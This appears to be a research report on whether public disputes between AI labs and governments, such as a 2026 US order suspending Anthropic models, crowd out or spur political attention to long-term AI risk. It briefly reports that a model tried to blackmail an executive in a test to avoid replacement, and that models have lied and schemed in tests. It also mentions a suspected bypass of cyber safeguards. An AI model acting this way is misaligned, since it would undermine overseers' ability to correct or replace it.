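# Whether public disputes between AI labs and governments damage political attention to long-term AI risk

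## The question and the terms it needs

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The government relaxed the controls on June 30, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

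For more than two weeks, a government and a leading AI company disagreed publicly about how dangerous an AI model was, specifically for hacking. Many researchers and some leaders of AI companies worry about a much larger danger. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Does a public dispute over hacking, or over a contract, make politicians more or less likely to take up that larger danger?

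A public dispute could affect attention to long-term AI risk in several ways. Crowding out occurs when attention to one issue reduces attention to another, and spillover occurs when it increases attention to a related one. Narrowing occurs when people still discuss a large issue but treat it as a smaller one, for example when Congress discusses superintelligence only as a software security flaw. A dispute can also send a party cue, in which politicians signal to their supporters which side of an issue is theirs.

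### The companies, the models and the risk

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so models lose the label as more capable ones are released. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training.

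Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. Politicians often confuse it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches humans across the full range of mental tasks.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but official definitions differ in how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also includes cases in which people can no longer reliably steer a model, change it or switch it off. Under the stricter definition, an AI system that misbehaves in a test is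 at most a warning sign. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control requires a system that is capable of undermining human control, tends to use that capability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

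Long-term AI risk is the risk that future, far more capable AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. This could happen through loss of control or through deliberate misuse, such as engineering a virus. The name is traditional but misleading about timing, because "long-term" here refers to the kind of harm, whenever it occurs. Anthropic employees have publicly warned that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport describes this warning in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in order to reject it.

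In this report, a public dispute is an open conflict between a lab and a government over a contract, a law or a model. The order of June 2026 concerned a model. Earlier that year, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a contract because the company wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Disputes over laws have mostly taken place in the states. Private negotiations do not count, since outsiders cannot pay attention to what they do not know about. Quarrels between two labs do not count either.

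### Four kinds of attention

Political attention is the time, coverage and effort that the press, the public, legislators and officials give to an issue. Attention in one group often changes independently of attention in the others, and researchers measure it differently for each group.

Researchers usually measure press attention by the number of articles or their share of all news. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 318 articles mentioning AI in the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. The researchers judged that only 74 of these were about AI, so a keyword count would have overstated the debate more than fourfold. They sorted the 74 by whether the core argument concerned no risk, a concrete near-term risk, or a hypothetical or existential one. The emphasis on near-term risk grew from 2022, even though an open letter calling for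 a pause in AI development put extinction in the international news in 2023. The sample is small and covers one country, but it suggests that coverage of AI should not be treated as coverage of long-term risk.

Public attention can be measured through internet searches and polls. The most useful poll question is one Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s, which is what they think is the most important problem facing the country. Respondents answer in their own words and can name any issue, so the answers track salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. Asking people whether they agree with a statement doesn't measure salience, because they can agree and never think about it again. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a poll of this kind from July 2023, in which 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed that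 reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Legislators leave a better record, in hearings, bills and speeches. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Attention to AI rose over the period, but speeches on AI and work still made up less than one percent of the total in 2026. A hearing is stronger evidence of attention than a speech because it takes up scarce committee time, though counting hearings doesn't show what the members heard. At the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, ten of the sixteen participants came from industry, and *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that their testimony centred on sweeping claims about future benefits.

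The executive branch is the hardest to observe. Orders, regulations, speeches, budgets and agency staffing give some indication, but officials do much of their work in private. The government had not published the June order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) discussed it, and outsiders knew its contents mainly through Anthropic.

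For all four groups, the level of attention can rise while its share falls. Suppose a country's newspapers print 10,000 articles in a month, 200 of them about AI and 50 of those about long-term risk. The next month a dispute breaks out, and of another 10,000 articles, 1,000 are about AI and 100 of those are about long-term risk. The level of attention to long-term risk has doubled. Its share of all news has also doubled, from 0.5 to 1 percent, but its share of AI coverage has fallen from 25 to 10 percent. Someone who looks only at AI coverage will report crowding out, while someone who counts articles will report spillover. The share of AI discussion is more useful if a legislator has a fixed number of hours for AI, and the level is more useful if the dispute leads the legislator to find more hours.

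### How issues rise and fall

Political scientists and sociologists have long studied how issues reach the political agenda and why they drop off it. In a classic study that Bruinsma and colleagues take as their starting point, McCombs and Shaw found that the news media strongly influence what people think about, but have less influence on what they conclude. Later Swedish research found that the public came to see heavily covered issues as more important over time, but found no such effect for issues low on the media agenda. If that holds for AI, a small rise in coverage of long-term risk may not make the public see it as more important.

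E. E. Schattschneider, in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), compared politics to a street fight whose outcome depends on whether the crowd joins in. He called the extent of the crowd's involvement the scope of conflict. The losing side has a reason to draw in bystanders, and the newcomers can change what the fight is about. A lab that has lost a government contract may therefore turn to the press, the courts and Congress, and some of the people it attracts may care about superintelligence. But he also argued that one conflict can displace another, because people who take sides in a big quarrel must set aside the divisions that mattered in smaller ones. His book therefore offers support for both spillover and crowding out.

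In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts worry about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution until people realise how much it would cost and whom it would inconvenience. Interest then declines and stays low for a long time, with occasional revivals. Downs added that an issue that has been through the cycle tends to keep more attention than one the public never discovered, partly because the agencies and programmes founded at the peak survive. On this view, the laws, offices and staff that outlive a news story are better evidence of its lasting effect than the fading of the story itself.

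Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave the clearest basis for crowding out in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). Newspapers have limited columns, committees have limited hearing days, and people have limited concern for matters beyond their own lives. Hilgartner and Bosk called this limit carrying capacity and argued that it, rather than the amount of harm in the world, determines how many problems receive wide attention at once. A committee calendar fills up sooner than a news website, so if disputes crowd out long-term risk, the effect should be easier to find in Congress than online.

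John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes how political attention can lead to law. Kingdon identified three largely independent streams: problems that officials recognise, policy proposals developed by specialists, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of government. When the three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and advocates who have a proposal ready can get it adopted. Kingdon also thought that a window for one subject makes a window for a related subject more likely. So a dispute about hacking could help to pass a law on loss of control, provided someone has already drafted one.

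Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed American policy on nuclear power and other issues over decades in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found long periods of stability broken by sudden shifts of attention. During the stable periods, a small circle of specialists, officials and companies runs a policy area with little interference. The shift comes when the public image of the issue changes and institutions that were not involved before claim a role. For AI, it is therefore worth recording who is handling the issue as well as how much they talk about it.

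Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is a study of focusing events. These are sudden, visible and fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at nearly the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effect depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use them. The order against Anthropic only partly fits this definition. It was sudden and everyone heard of it at once, but it was a government's response to a possible harm, and Anthropic said it knew of no bypass of its safeguards that had led to a harmful result.

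### Washington before the disputes of 2026

Long-term AI risk had one period of high official attention before the disputes of 2026. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that questions one of the main arguments for the risk, cites British prime minister Rishi Sunak's 2023 international summit and SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed the following year. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" during the 2023–2024 Congress. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Capitol Hill then gave AI little attention until Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026. That account omits a hearing in the summer of 2025, which is the best available baseline because it came after the first wave of interest and before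 the federal government's open conflicts with Anthropic.

The hearing took place on June 25, 2025, before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which can investigate and recommend but cannot advance bills. The committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), covers 100 minutes of discussion with three witnesses: defence scholar Thomas Mahnken, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by calling AI the centre of "a new Cold War" and did not mention superintelligence.

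Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army, defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention, and announced that he was working on an "AGI Safety Act". Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. Clark said that Anthropic's model Claude had tried, in an artificial test, to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. When the Republican Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry, Clark said no, because the companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

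Fourteen members spoke, and eight of them mentioned AGI, superintelligence or the safety of advanced AI. Only four, Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Jill Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran, raised the possibility of AI escaping or defying human control. Tokuda asked most directly whether any country's loss of control could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, and the witnesses were to answer in writing.

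Observers drew different conclusions. Transformer wrote in *Washington is waking up to AGI* that members showed an understanding "unthinkable just months ago", but recalled a similar wave of interest in spring 2023. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that this was the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress, but pointed out that most of the talk was about beating China. He also criticised Clark for repeatedly stopping short of telling members how bad the situation was.

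The transcript supports the complaint about China. Ritchie Torres described superintelligence as a prize that would make its first owner the superpower of the century. Moran asked an informed question about AI that conducts its own research, then asked for the red line that "we cannot allow the Chinese to crossover". The bill that Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced that day would have barred federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models, while the AGI bill was still in preparation. Political attention was therefore already narrowing before the federal government and Anthropic fell out in public, so the quarrels of 2026 cannot be the only cause.

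Few members of Congress outside that committee room showed interest in the subject. The undated *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to collect every member's public statements and another to score them. Its author calls the scores noisy, so the results are a rough guide. The search found no substantial statements about AI at all from 151 members. About 20 of the 535 appeared to take AGI seriously, with no clear difference between the parties, although most of those with the strongest fears for humanity were Democrats. Of the 21 members on the author's list, seven worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. Two of the others, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, were listed for their remarks at the June hearing.

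## The arguments that disputes distract and the arguments that they help

Few members of Congress were thinking about superintelligence when the disputes of 2026 began. People who fear distraction can argue that so little attention is easy to lose, while those who welcome the disputes can say Congress had hardly any to lose. Most commentators defend one or two steps of a longer argument, and a writer who accepts one step may well reject the next, so writing out every step and testing each separately is useful.

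### How a dispute could crowd out long-term risk

The crowding-out argument has five premises:

1. The press, the public and officials have limited attention for AI.
2. A dispute between a lab and a government takes up part of that attention.
3. Some of what the dispute takes would otherwise have gone to long-term risk.
4. The dispute brings long-term risk less attention than it takes away.
5. Policy on long-term risk suffers from the loss.

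Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of carrying capacity supports the claim that attention is limited, but the limit they described covers all public problems together. A newspaper can give AI more space by cutting back on trade policy or football. In the summer of 2026 Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI politics, told the podcast ChinaTalk that AI news was filling a lot more newspaper pages. If total AI coverage grows by as much as a dispute takes up, other AI subjects lose no coverage. Researchers can check this by counting articles and committee hours before and during a dispute. The limit is stricter for people who already work on AI full time, such as a newspaper's only AI correspondent, because the time they spend on a dispute has to come from their other work on AI.

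Some critics of the AI industry also assume that issues compete for attention, but they argue that long-term risk crowds out other issues. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection that hides the failure of public regulators. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a harsher version, in which every inch of newspaper space given to human extinction is taken from coverage of plagiarism and water use. Alexander rejects this as an account of why AI companies warn about extinction. Whether newspaper space works that way is a separate question, but if it does, long-term risk sometimes displaces other issues.

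A dispute can also go unnoticed. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* points out that Congress cannot involve itself in the government's use of export controls on an AI model unless members know about the episode. A dispute that legislators ignore does not reduce the legislature's attention to long-term risk, whatever its effect on newspaper coverage. Records of hearings and polls asking whether people have heard of a dispute would show which groups it reached.

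The most doubtful premise is that long-term risk would otherwise have received some of the attention that disputes get. In a week without a dispute, editors might run stories about data centres, chatbots for children or a war. Few members of Congress took AGI seriously, so a typical member who spent an hour on the Fable order probably would not have spent it on loss of control. Testing the premise would require knowing what people dropped, such as which hearings a committee postponed, or what reporters who used to cover long-term risk wrote about instead. The premise is more plausible for advocacy groups and research institutes that specialise in long-term risk, because almost any work their staff set aside to deal with a dispute would have concerned that risk.

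A dispute may draw more attention to long-term risk than it takes away, because advocates use disputes as occasions to write about superintelligence. During the quarrel over the Pentagon contract, PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* criticised Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use while dropping a commitment that would have slowed the race to superintelligence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed case for regulating frontier AI, and that Washington twice restricted or delayed access to models during the same period. The timing doesn't establish that the government's actions prompted the essays. To measure how a dispute affects attention, researchers would need to separate articles that explain long-term risk from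 those that merely mention it or leave it out, because a sentence about extinction at the end of a story on contract law is a poor replacement for a whole article on the subject. They would also need to account for how many people read each article.

Finally, less attention might not harm policy. In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht argued that once an AI issue becomes prominent, the outcome depends more on the public mood than on the merits of the policy. If unemployment rises for any reason, voters who have heard that AI takes jobs will blame AI, and politicians will fit the issue to their existing messages. Leicht accepts that some goals, such as large-scale redistribution, need public pressure. Pressure also works well for blocking policies, as when a coalition that agreed on little else defeated federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. But he argues that safety rules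 for frontier models and international treaties need precision. A clumsy rule on releasing models could lead labs to keep their strongest systems for internal use, where the public has less influence over them.

Advocates of regulation often reply that AI companies will spend heavily against any rule, so quiet compromise fails without public pressure. Leicht calls this a rational reaction to an industry that refuses to compromise, and he admits he is uneasy about delaying the public's say. His argument is also less reassuring during a dispute, because the dispute has already made AI prominent and ended the quiet he wants, even if nobody mentions superintelligence. The best evidence of whether disputes damage policy would be the history of particular provisions. If a committee drops a draft clause on loss of control when a dispute begins, the dispute has probably damaged policy, but if nobody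 had drafted such a clause, a dip in attention changed little.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is only as strong as the claim about what people would otherwise have focused on. It is therefore weak as a general account of Congress or the public, who already gave long-term risk little attention before the disputes, and considerably stronger as an account of a few dozen specialists.

### How a dispute could do damage without crowding anything out

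A dispute could double coverage of long-term risk and still make good policy less likely. Officials might come to treat the risk as a smaller problem, it might become a partisan issue, or people might stop believing those who warn about it.

Narrowing is the easiest of these effects to find in 2026. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the US system for overseeing new models was "dramatically over-indexed on cyber", because it was prompted by the announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The system gives defenders early access to a model so that they can fix flaws in their software before its wider release. This is sensible for hacking but makes little sense for a model that could design new pathogens, since nobody can repair human bodies in advance or stockpile a vaccine for every pathogen the model might find. It also does little about loss of control, which could happen inside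 a lab before any release.

A dispute over a particular model can narrow the discussion to that model. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, wrote that the problem was the general rise in AI capabilities. He expected other leading models to be no more than a few months behind Fable 5, and models that anyone can download to be less than a year behind. In his view, a ban could at best delay progress briefly, which would help only if governments used the time to agree on what to do, and he saw no institution through which they could. His objection supports the claim that disputes narrow the discussion, but his article is also a counterexample, because it used the dispute to explain to general readers that a capable AI will find loopholes wherever its makers forget to impose restrictions.

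Attention can narrow to people as well as to models. *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Kate Aronoff, 2026) argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their views and morals rather than rules for their companies. Aronoff's earlier New Republic article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building God*, argues that executives who describe their products as awe-inspiring make themselves look like the only people capable of regulating them. Aronoff doubts that anyone is building a godlike AI and is not defending attention to superintelligence, but the point about personalities also applies to long-term risk. A quarrel between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary is easy to cover as a story about two men, and that coverage can run for weeks without anyone asking what the law should require.

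In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) observe that people tend to explain work on existential safety (preventing human extinction) through its smaller, more familiar uses. They welcome this because present-day problems have a lot in common with the larger one, but they warn that a safety technique that works on today's AI and fails on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security. Similarly, a rule written to address AI-assisted hacking could give officials experience in testing models, which they would need for any larger risk, or it could convince them that their work was done. Leicht thinks officials who accept that AI is dangerous because it can be used for hacking are closer to accepting its other dangers than officials who regard it as ordinary software. One could judge which effect is stronger by checking whether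 the rules that follow a dispute eventually cover more than its original subject.

Even when a dispute draws attention to AI risk, it can do harm through party cues. Critch and Krueger feared that arguments about existential safety could become tied to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change had in the United States. They cited research suggesting that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and that political pressure can affect which problems scientists choose to study. If a Republican president denounces a lab known for its safety warnings, his supporters may hear more about AI risk than ever before and conclude that it is the other party's cause. Before 2026, the few members of Congress who took AGI seriously came from both parties, so there was bipartisan interest to lose.

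However, voters can take different cues from different disputes. A voter who trusted the administration could have concluded from the contract dispute that cautious labs are a nuisance, and from the June order that powerful AI is a threat. A partisan issue also may not always fare worse than a neglected one, because parties pass laws. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* found that politicising AI's economic effects shifted people's policy preferences but made them less willing to take political action. The most useful evidence on long-term risk would be polls that asked the same question before and after a dispute and reported the answers by party.

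The remaining worry is that disputes make a lab's warnings less credible. In December 2025, before the federal government and Anthropic fell out over the contract, Leicht argued in *Anthropic Against Itself* that the company could not keep trying to be a neutral source of information, an advocate of particular laws and a political outsider all at once. He considered the role of neutral source the most valuable. Many advocates hope for a "warning shot", an early accident or near miss that frightens governments into acting. But somebody has to recognise the near miss, trace it to AI and explain how much worse it could have been. A lab can see how people use its models and what its unreleased models can do, and it has a commercial reason not to exaggerate the danger. Once it is fighting for a law or against an administration, opponents can dismiss its findings as part of the fight. Leicht added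 that this gives the lab a reason to publish still more alarming findings to make up for the disbelief.

A hypothetical example shows how large the discount could be. Suppose an official thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. She believes the lab would issue a warning in 80 percent of cases where the model is dangerous and in 5 percent of cases where it is not. If the lab then issues a warning, she should raise her estimate to 64 percent. Now suppose that after a year of public quarrels she raises the 5 percent figure to 40 percent. The same warning should then raise her estimate to only 18 percent, even if the lab is as honest as before.

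In his article, Schneier discounted Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in this way, calling it "obviously self-serving" and noting that few outsiders could check the company's claims. Critch and Krueger described the same danger more broadly, writing that too many unreasonable alarms could make any discussion of existential safety look inflammatory.

A dispute could also raise a lab's credibility, since a company that loses a contract over a principle gives people some reason to think it means what it says. Warnings also come from outside the labs. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. Independent researchers can therefore warn about the general risk without the labs. But they cannot report what an unreleased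 model did inside a lab last week, and a lab's loss of credibility would matter most for reports of that kind. Researchers could look for such a loss by comparing how officials respond to a lab's disclosures before and after a dispute.

### How a dispute could draw attention in

The salience argument also has five premises:

1. Long-term risk is abstract and gets little attention by default.
2. A dispute makes it concrete.
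3. Coverage of the dispute explains why someone considers the model dangerous.
4. Some of the officials whom the dispute draws in stay with the subject.
5. Advocates have a proposal ready for them.

Leicht told ChinaTalk that catastrophic risks from AI rarely become prominent by themselves, because the scenarios that would frighten people into action are mostly too catastrophic to wait for. This supports the premise that long-term risk gets little attention "by default". One could object that the subject got plenty of attention in 2023 without any dispute between a lab and a government, and Bode thinks the press keeps returning to it. The premise therefore fits legislatures better than newspapers. Measuring attention in months without a dispute, summit or new open letter would show how low it ordinarily is.

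The claim that a dispute makes the risk concrete is harder to assess. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that favours a halt to frontier development, lists the conditions an event must meet to lead to effective action against superintelligence. The event must happen early enough to matter, and it must be sudden, unexpected and vivid. People must blame AI for it and respond with hostility to further AI development rather than demands for more AI. A suitable policy must also be available. The post's examples, which are cyberattacks, show how hard these conditions are to meet. In 2021 a ransomware attack led to the closure of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The attack made a deep impression because people queued for petrol. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically more sophisticated but cut the supply only for hours, and few people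 outside the security world remember them.

The post is about harmful events and does not rate disputes, but its conditions are a useful test for the order of June 12. The order was sudden and clearly involved AI, but the experience was mild. Anthropic's customers lost a product for less than three weeks, and many of them had good reason to be angry at the government or the company instead of worrying about AI. Even incidents that illustrate loss of control much more directly have had little effect. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* lists models that have lied, schemed and attempted blackmail, mostly in tests. These incidents did not cause the alarm that some people around 2010 expected if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. A dispute does have an advantage over a test result, because it shows that a government has treated the danger as real. Surveys could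 measure whether that makes a difference by asking people, before and after a dispute, to describe in their own words what they think could go wrong with AI.

Coverage of a dispute may explain the wrong danger. Someone who followed the Fable story would have learned about software flaws and export law, but could easily have missed loss of control. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, whose author runs a think tank, argues that Fable 5 created a brief period of attention, during which policymakers worried about the wrong risks. People probably learn even less about AI's dangers from contract disputes, since the parties can argue about who decides how the military uses a model without claiming that the model itself is dangerous. Researchers could check this for any dispute by reading a sample of the coverage and recording which dangers it explains.

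The claim about officials has better support. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the hacking scare had drawn in treasury secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, neither of whom worked mainly on AI. He attributed Bessent's role largely to chance, because worried banks had contacted the Treasury. Leicht did not know whether these officials had begun to worry about other dangers, so they may stop paying attention to AI once they consider hacking under control. It would be reasonable to wait a year, then check their speeches, staff appointments and budget requests to see whether they stayed involved.

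Twelve days after the export order, Andrea Miotti used it to argue in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that Washington was taking AI's effect on national security seriously but "missing the bigger picture". Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. He proposed that the United States ban its development at home and negotiate an international ban with inspections. He argues that the ban could be enforced because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and satellites can see the largest data centres. Countries in the agreement could punish countries outside it with sanctions and export controls. He thinks the chance to enforce a ban may disappear within several years, as better algorithms and smaller hardware make development easier to hide.

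Miotti's article is good evidence that advocates had a proposal ready, but it is less clear whether officials could have adopted it. He concedes that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, but replies that people once said the same about controlling nuclear weapons. He also points to a 2025 call for a ban, supported by Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Leicht doubts the terms more than the level of support. A halt to frontier development would cost the United States one of its few clear leads over China while China went on improving its chip industry. A fair treaty would therefore have to cover that industry too, and verifying this inside China would be extremely difficult. A treaty could also take years, while an official who only wants to stop foreigners from using one model for hacking can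 issue an export order that takes effect the same day.

Proposals on other subjects compete for the same opening. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* describes a senator's plan to combine bills on children's online safety, deepfakes and age checks in app stores. All were already in draft and address harms that most voters understand. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* concludes that an alarming event achieves little unless advocates have prepared the public for it. Leicht is sceptical of seeking attention, but he similarly advises working out good policies before an issue becomes prominent and getting them to the politicians likely to take up the issue.

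Advocates who lack the numbers to pass a law may look for allies with other complaints about AI. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning data centre construction until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and keep electricity prices down. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, noted that Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim concluded that people who worry about catastrophe are "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, because environmental and labour groups have more members and bigger lobbies. He still thought populism might be the only way to get existential risk considered at all, if someone could build a lasting coalition around both kinds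 of concern.

The main objection to this strategy is that the larger partners will decide what the coalition asks for. A ban on data centres could satisfy people who worry about electricity bills and still leave labs free to train more capable models in the data centres they already have. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht also argued that the prospects of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill depended more on what voters thought of democratic socialism than on anything about AI. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez were not responding to a quarrel between a lab and the government, so their bill is weak evidence of what disputes cause. But a dispute that angers people about AI in general would bring them into this same coalition, where the larger partners would still set the demands. Whether the junior partner, people worried about loss of control, gains anything can be judged by how many of the coalition's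 demands concern that risk and whether those demands survive negotiation.

### One dispute, several verdicts

Both arguments can be partly right about the same dispute. Suppose that newspapers in some country publish 1,000 articles about AI in an ordinary month, and that 100 of these discuss long-term risk. Then a lab and the government begin a public dispute. The table gives invented figures for the next six months. Its last column is a running total of the articles on long-term risk beyond the usual 100 a month.

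| Month | Articles about AI | Articles on long-term risk | Share of AI coverage | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | |
| 1 | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | +100 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 150 | 6% | +150 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 90 | 6% | +140 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 80 | 6.7% | +120 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | +100 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | +80 |

In the first month, coverage of long-term risk doubles, but its share of AI coverage halves. By the third month the number of articles has also fallen below its old level, perhaps because the reporters who used to write about long-term risk are now covering the lab's lawsuits. Over the six months, the dispute still produces 80 extra articles. If coverage then stays at 80 articles a month, that gain is gone by the end of month 10, and from month 11 total coverage is lower than it would have been without the dispute.

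This assumes that coverage would otherwise have stayed at 100 articles a month. If it had already been growing by 10 articles a month, newspapers would have published 810 articles on long-term risk in those six months without the dispute. They published 680, so the dispute would have reduced coverage by 130 articles. If coverage had been shrinking by 10 articles a month, as it might after a summit or a famous open letter, they would have published only 390 without the dispute, so it would have added 290. Counting the articles more carefully can't show which estimate is right, because the difference depends on how many would have been published without the dispute.

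Article counts are also a poor measure of lasting effects. If a committee hires an adviser on loss of control in month 2 and she is still there three years later, the dispute may have helped, as Downs would have expected, even though a count of articles at the end of the first year shows a loss. For claims about policy, a year is therefore about the shortest useful period to study. It is harder to estimate what would have happened without the dispute. Researchers can't get that estimate from newspaper archives, but they can get it from an experiment that shows news of a dispute to some people and withholds it from others.

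## Experiments on whether one issue drives out another

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that showed people news of a lab's dispute with a government and then measured their concern about AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from research on other subjects. Researchers have measured personal worry, poll answers, minutes of television news and foreign aid decisions, and whether issues seem to compete depends heavily on the measure used.

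### Extinction headlines and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

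Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential threats from AI, one about immediate harms and one about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact if the outcome occurred. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

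The table gives the effects of reading the headlines about existential risk. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one measured if the headlines changed nothing, corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
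| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. It rose in Study 1 and dropped by 0.42 points in Study 2, but that drop just missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The correction for multiple comparisons matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At a 5 percent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance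 even if the headlines had no effect.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if existential harm means human extinction. People may not use a ten-point scale to compare harms of such different sizes, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small changes in the ratings.

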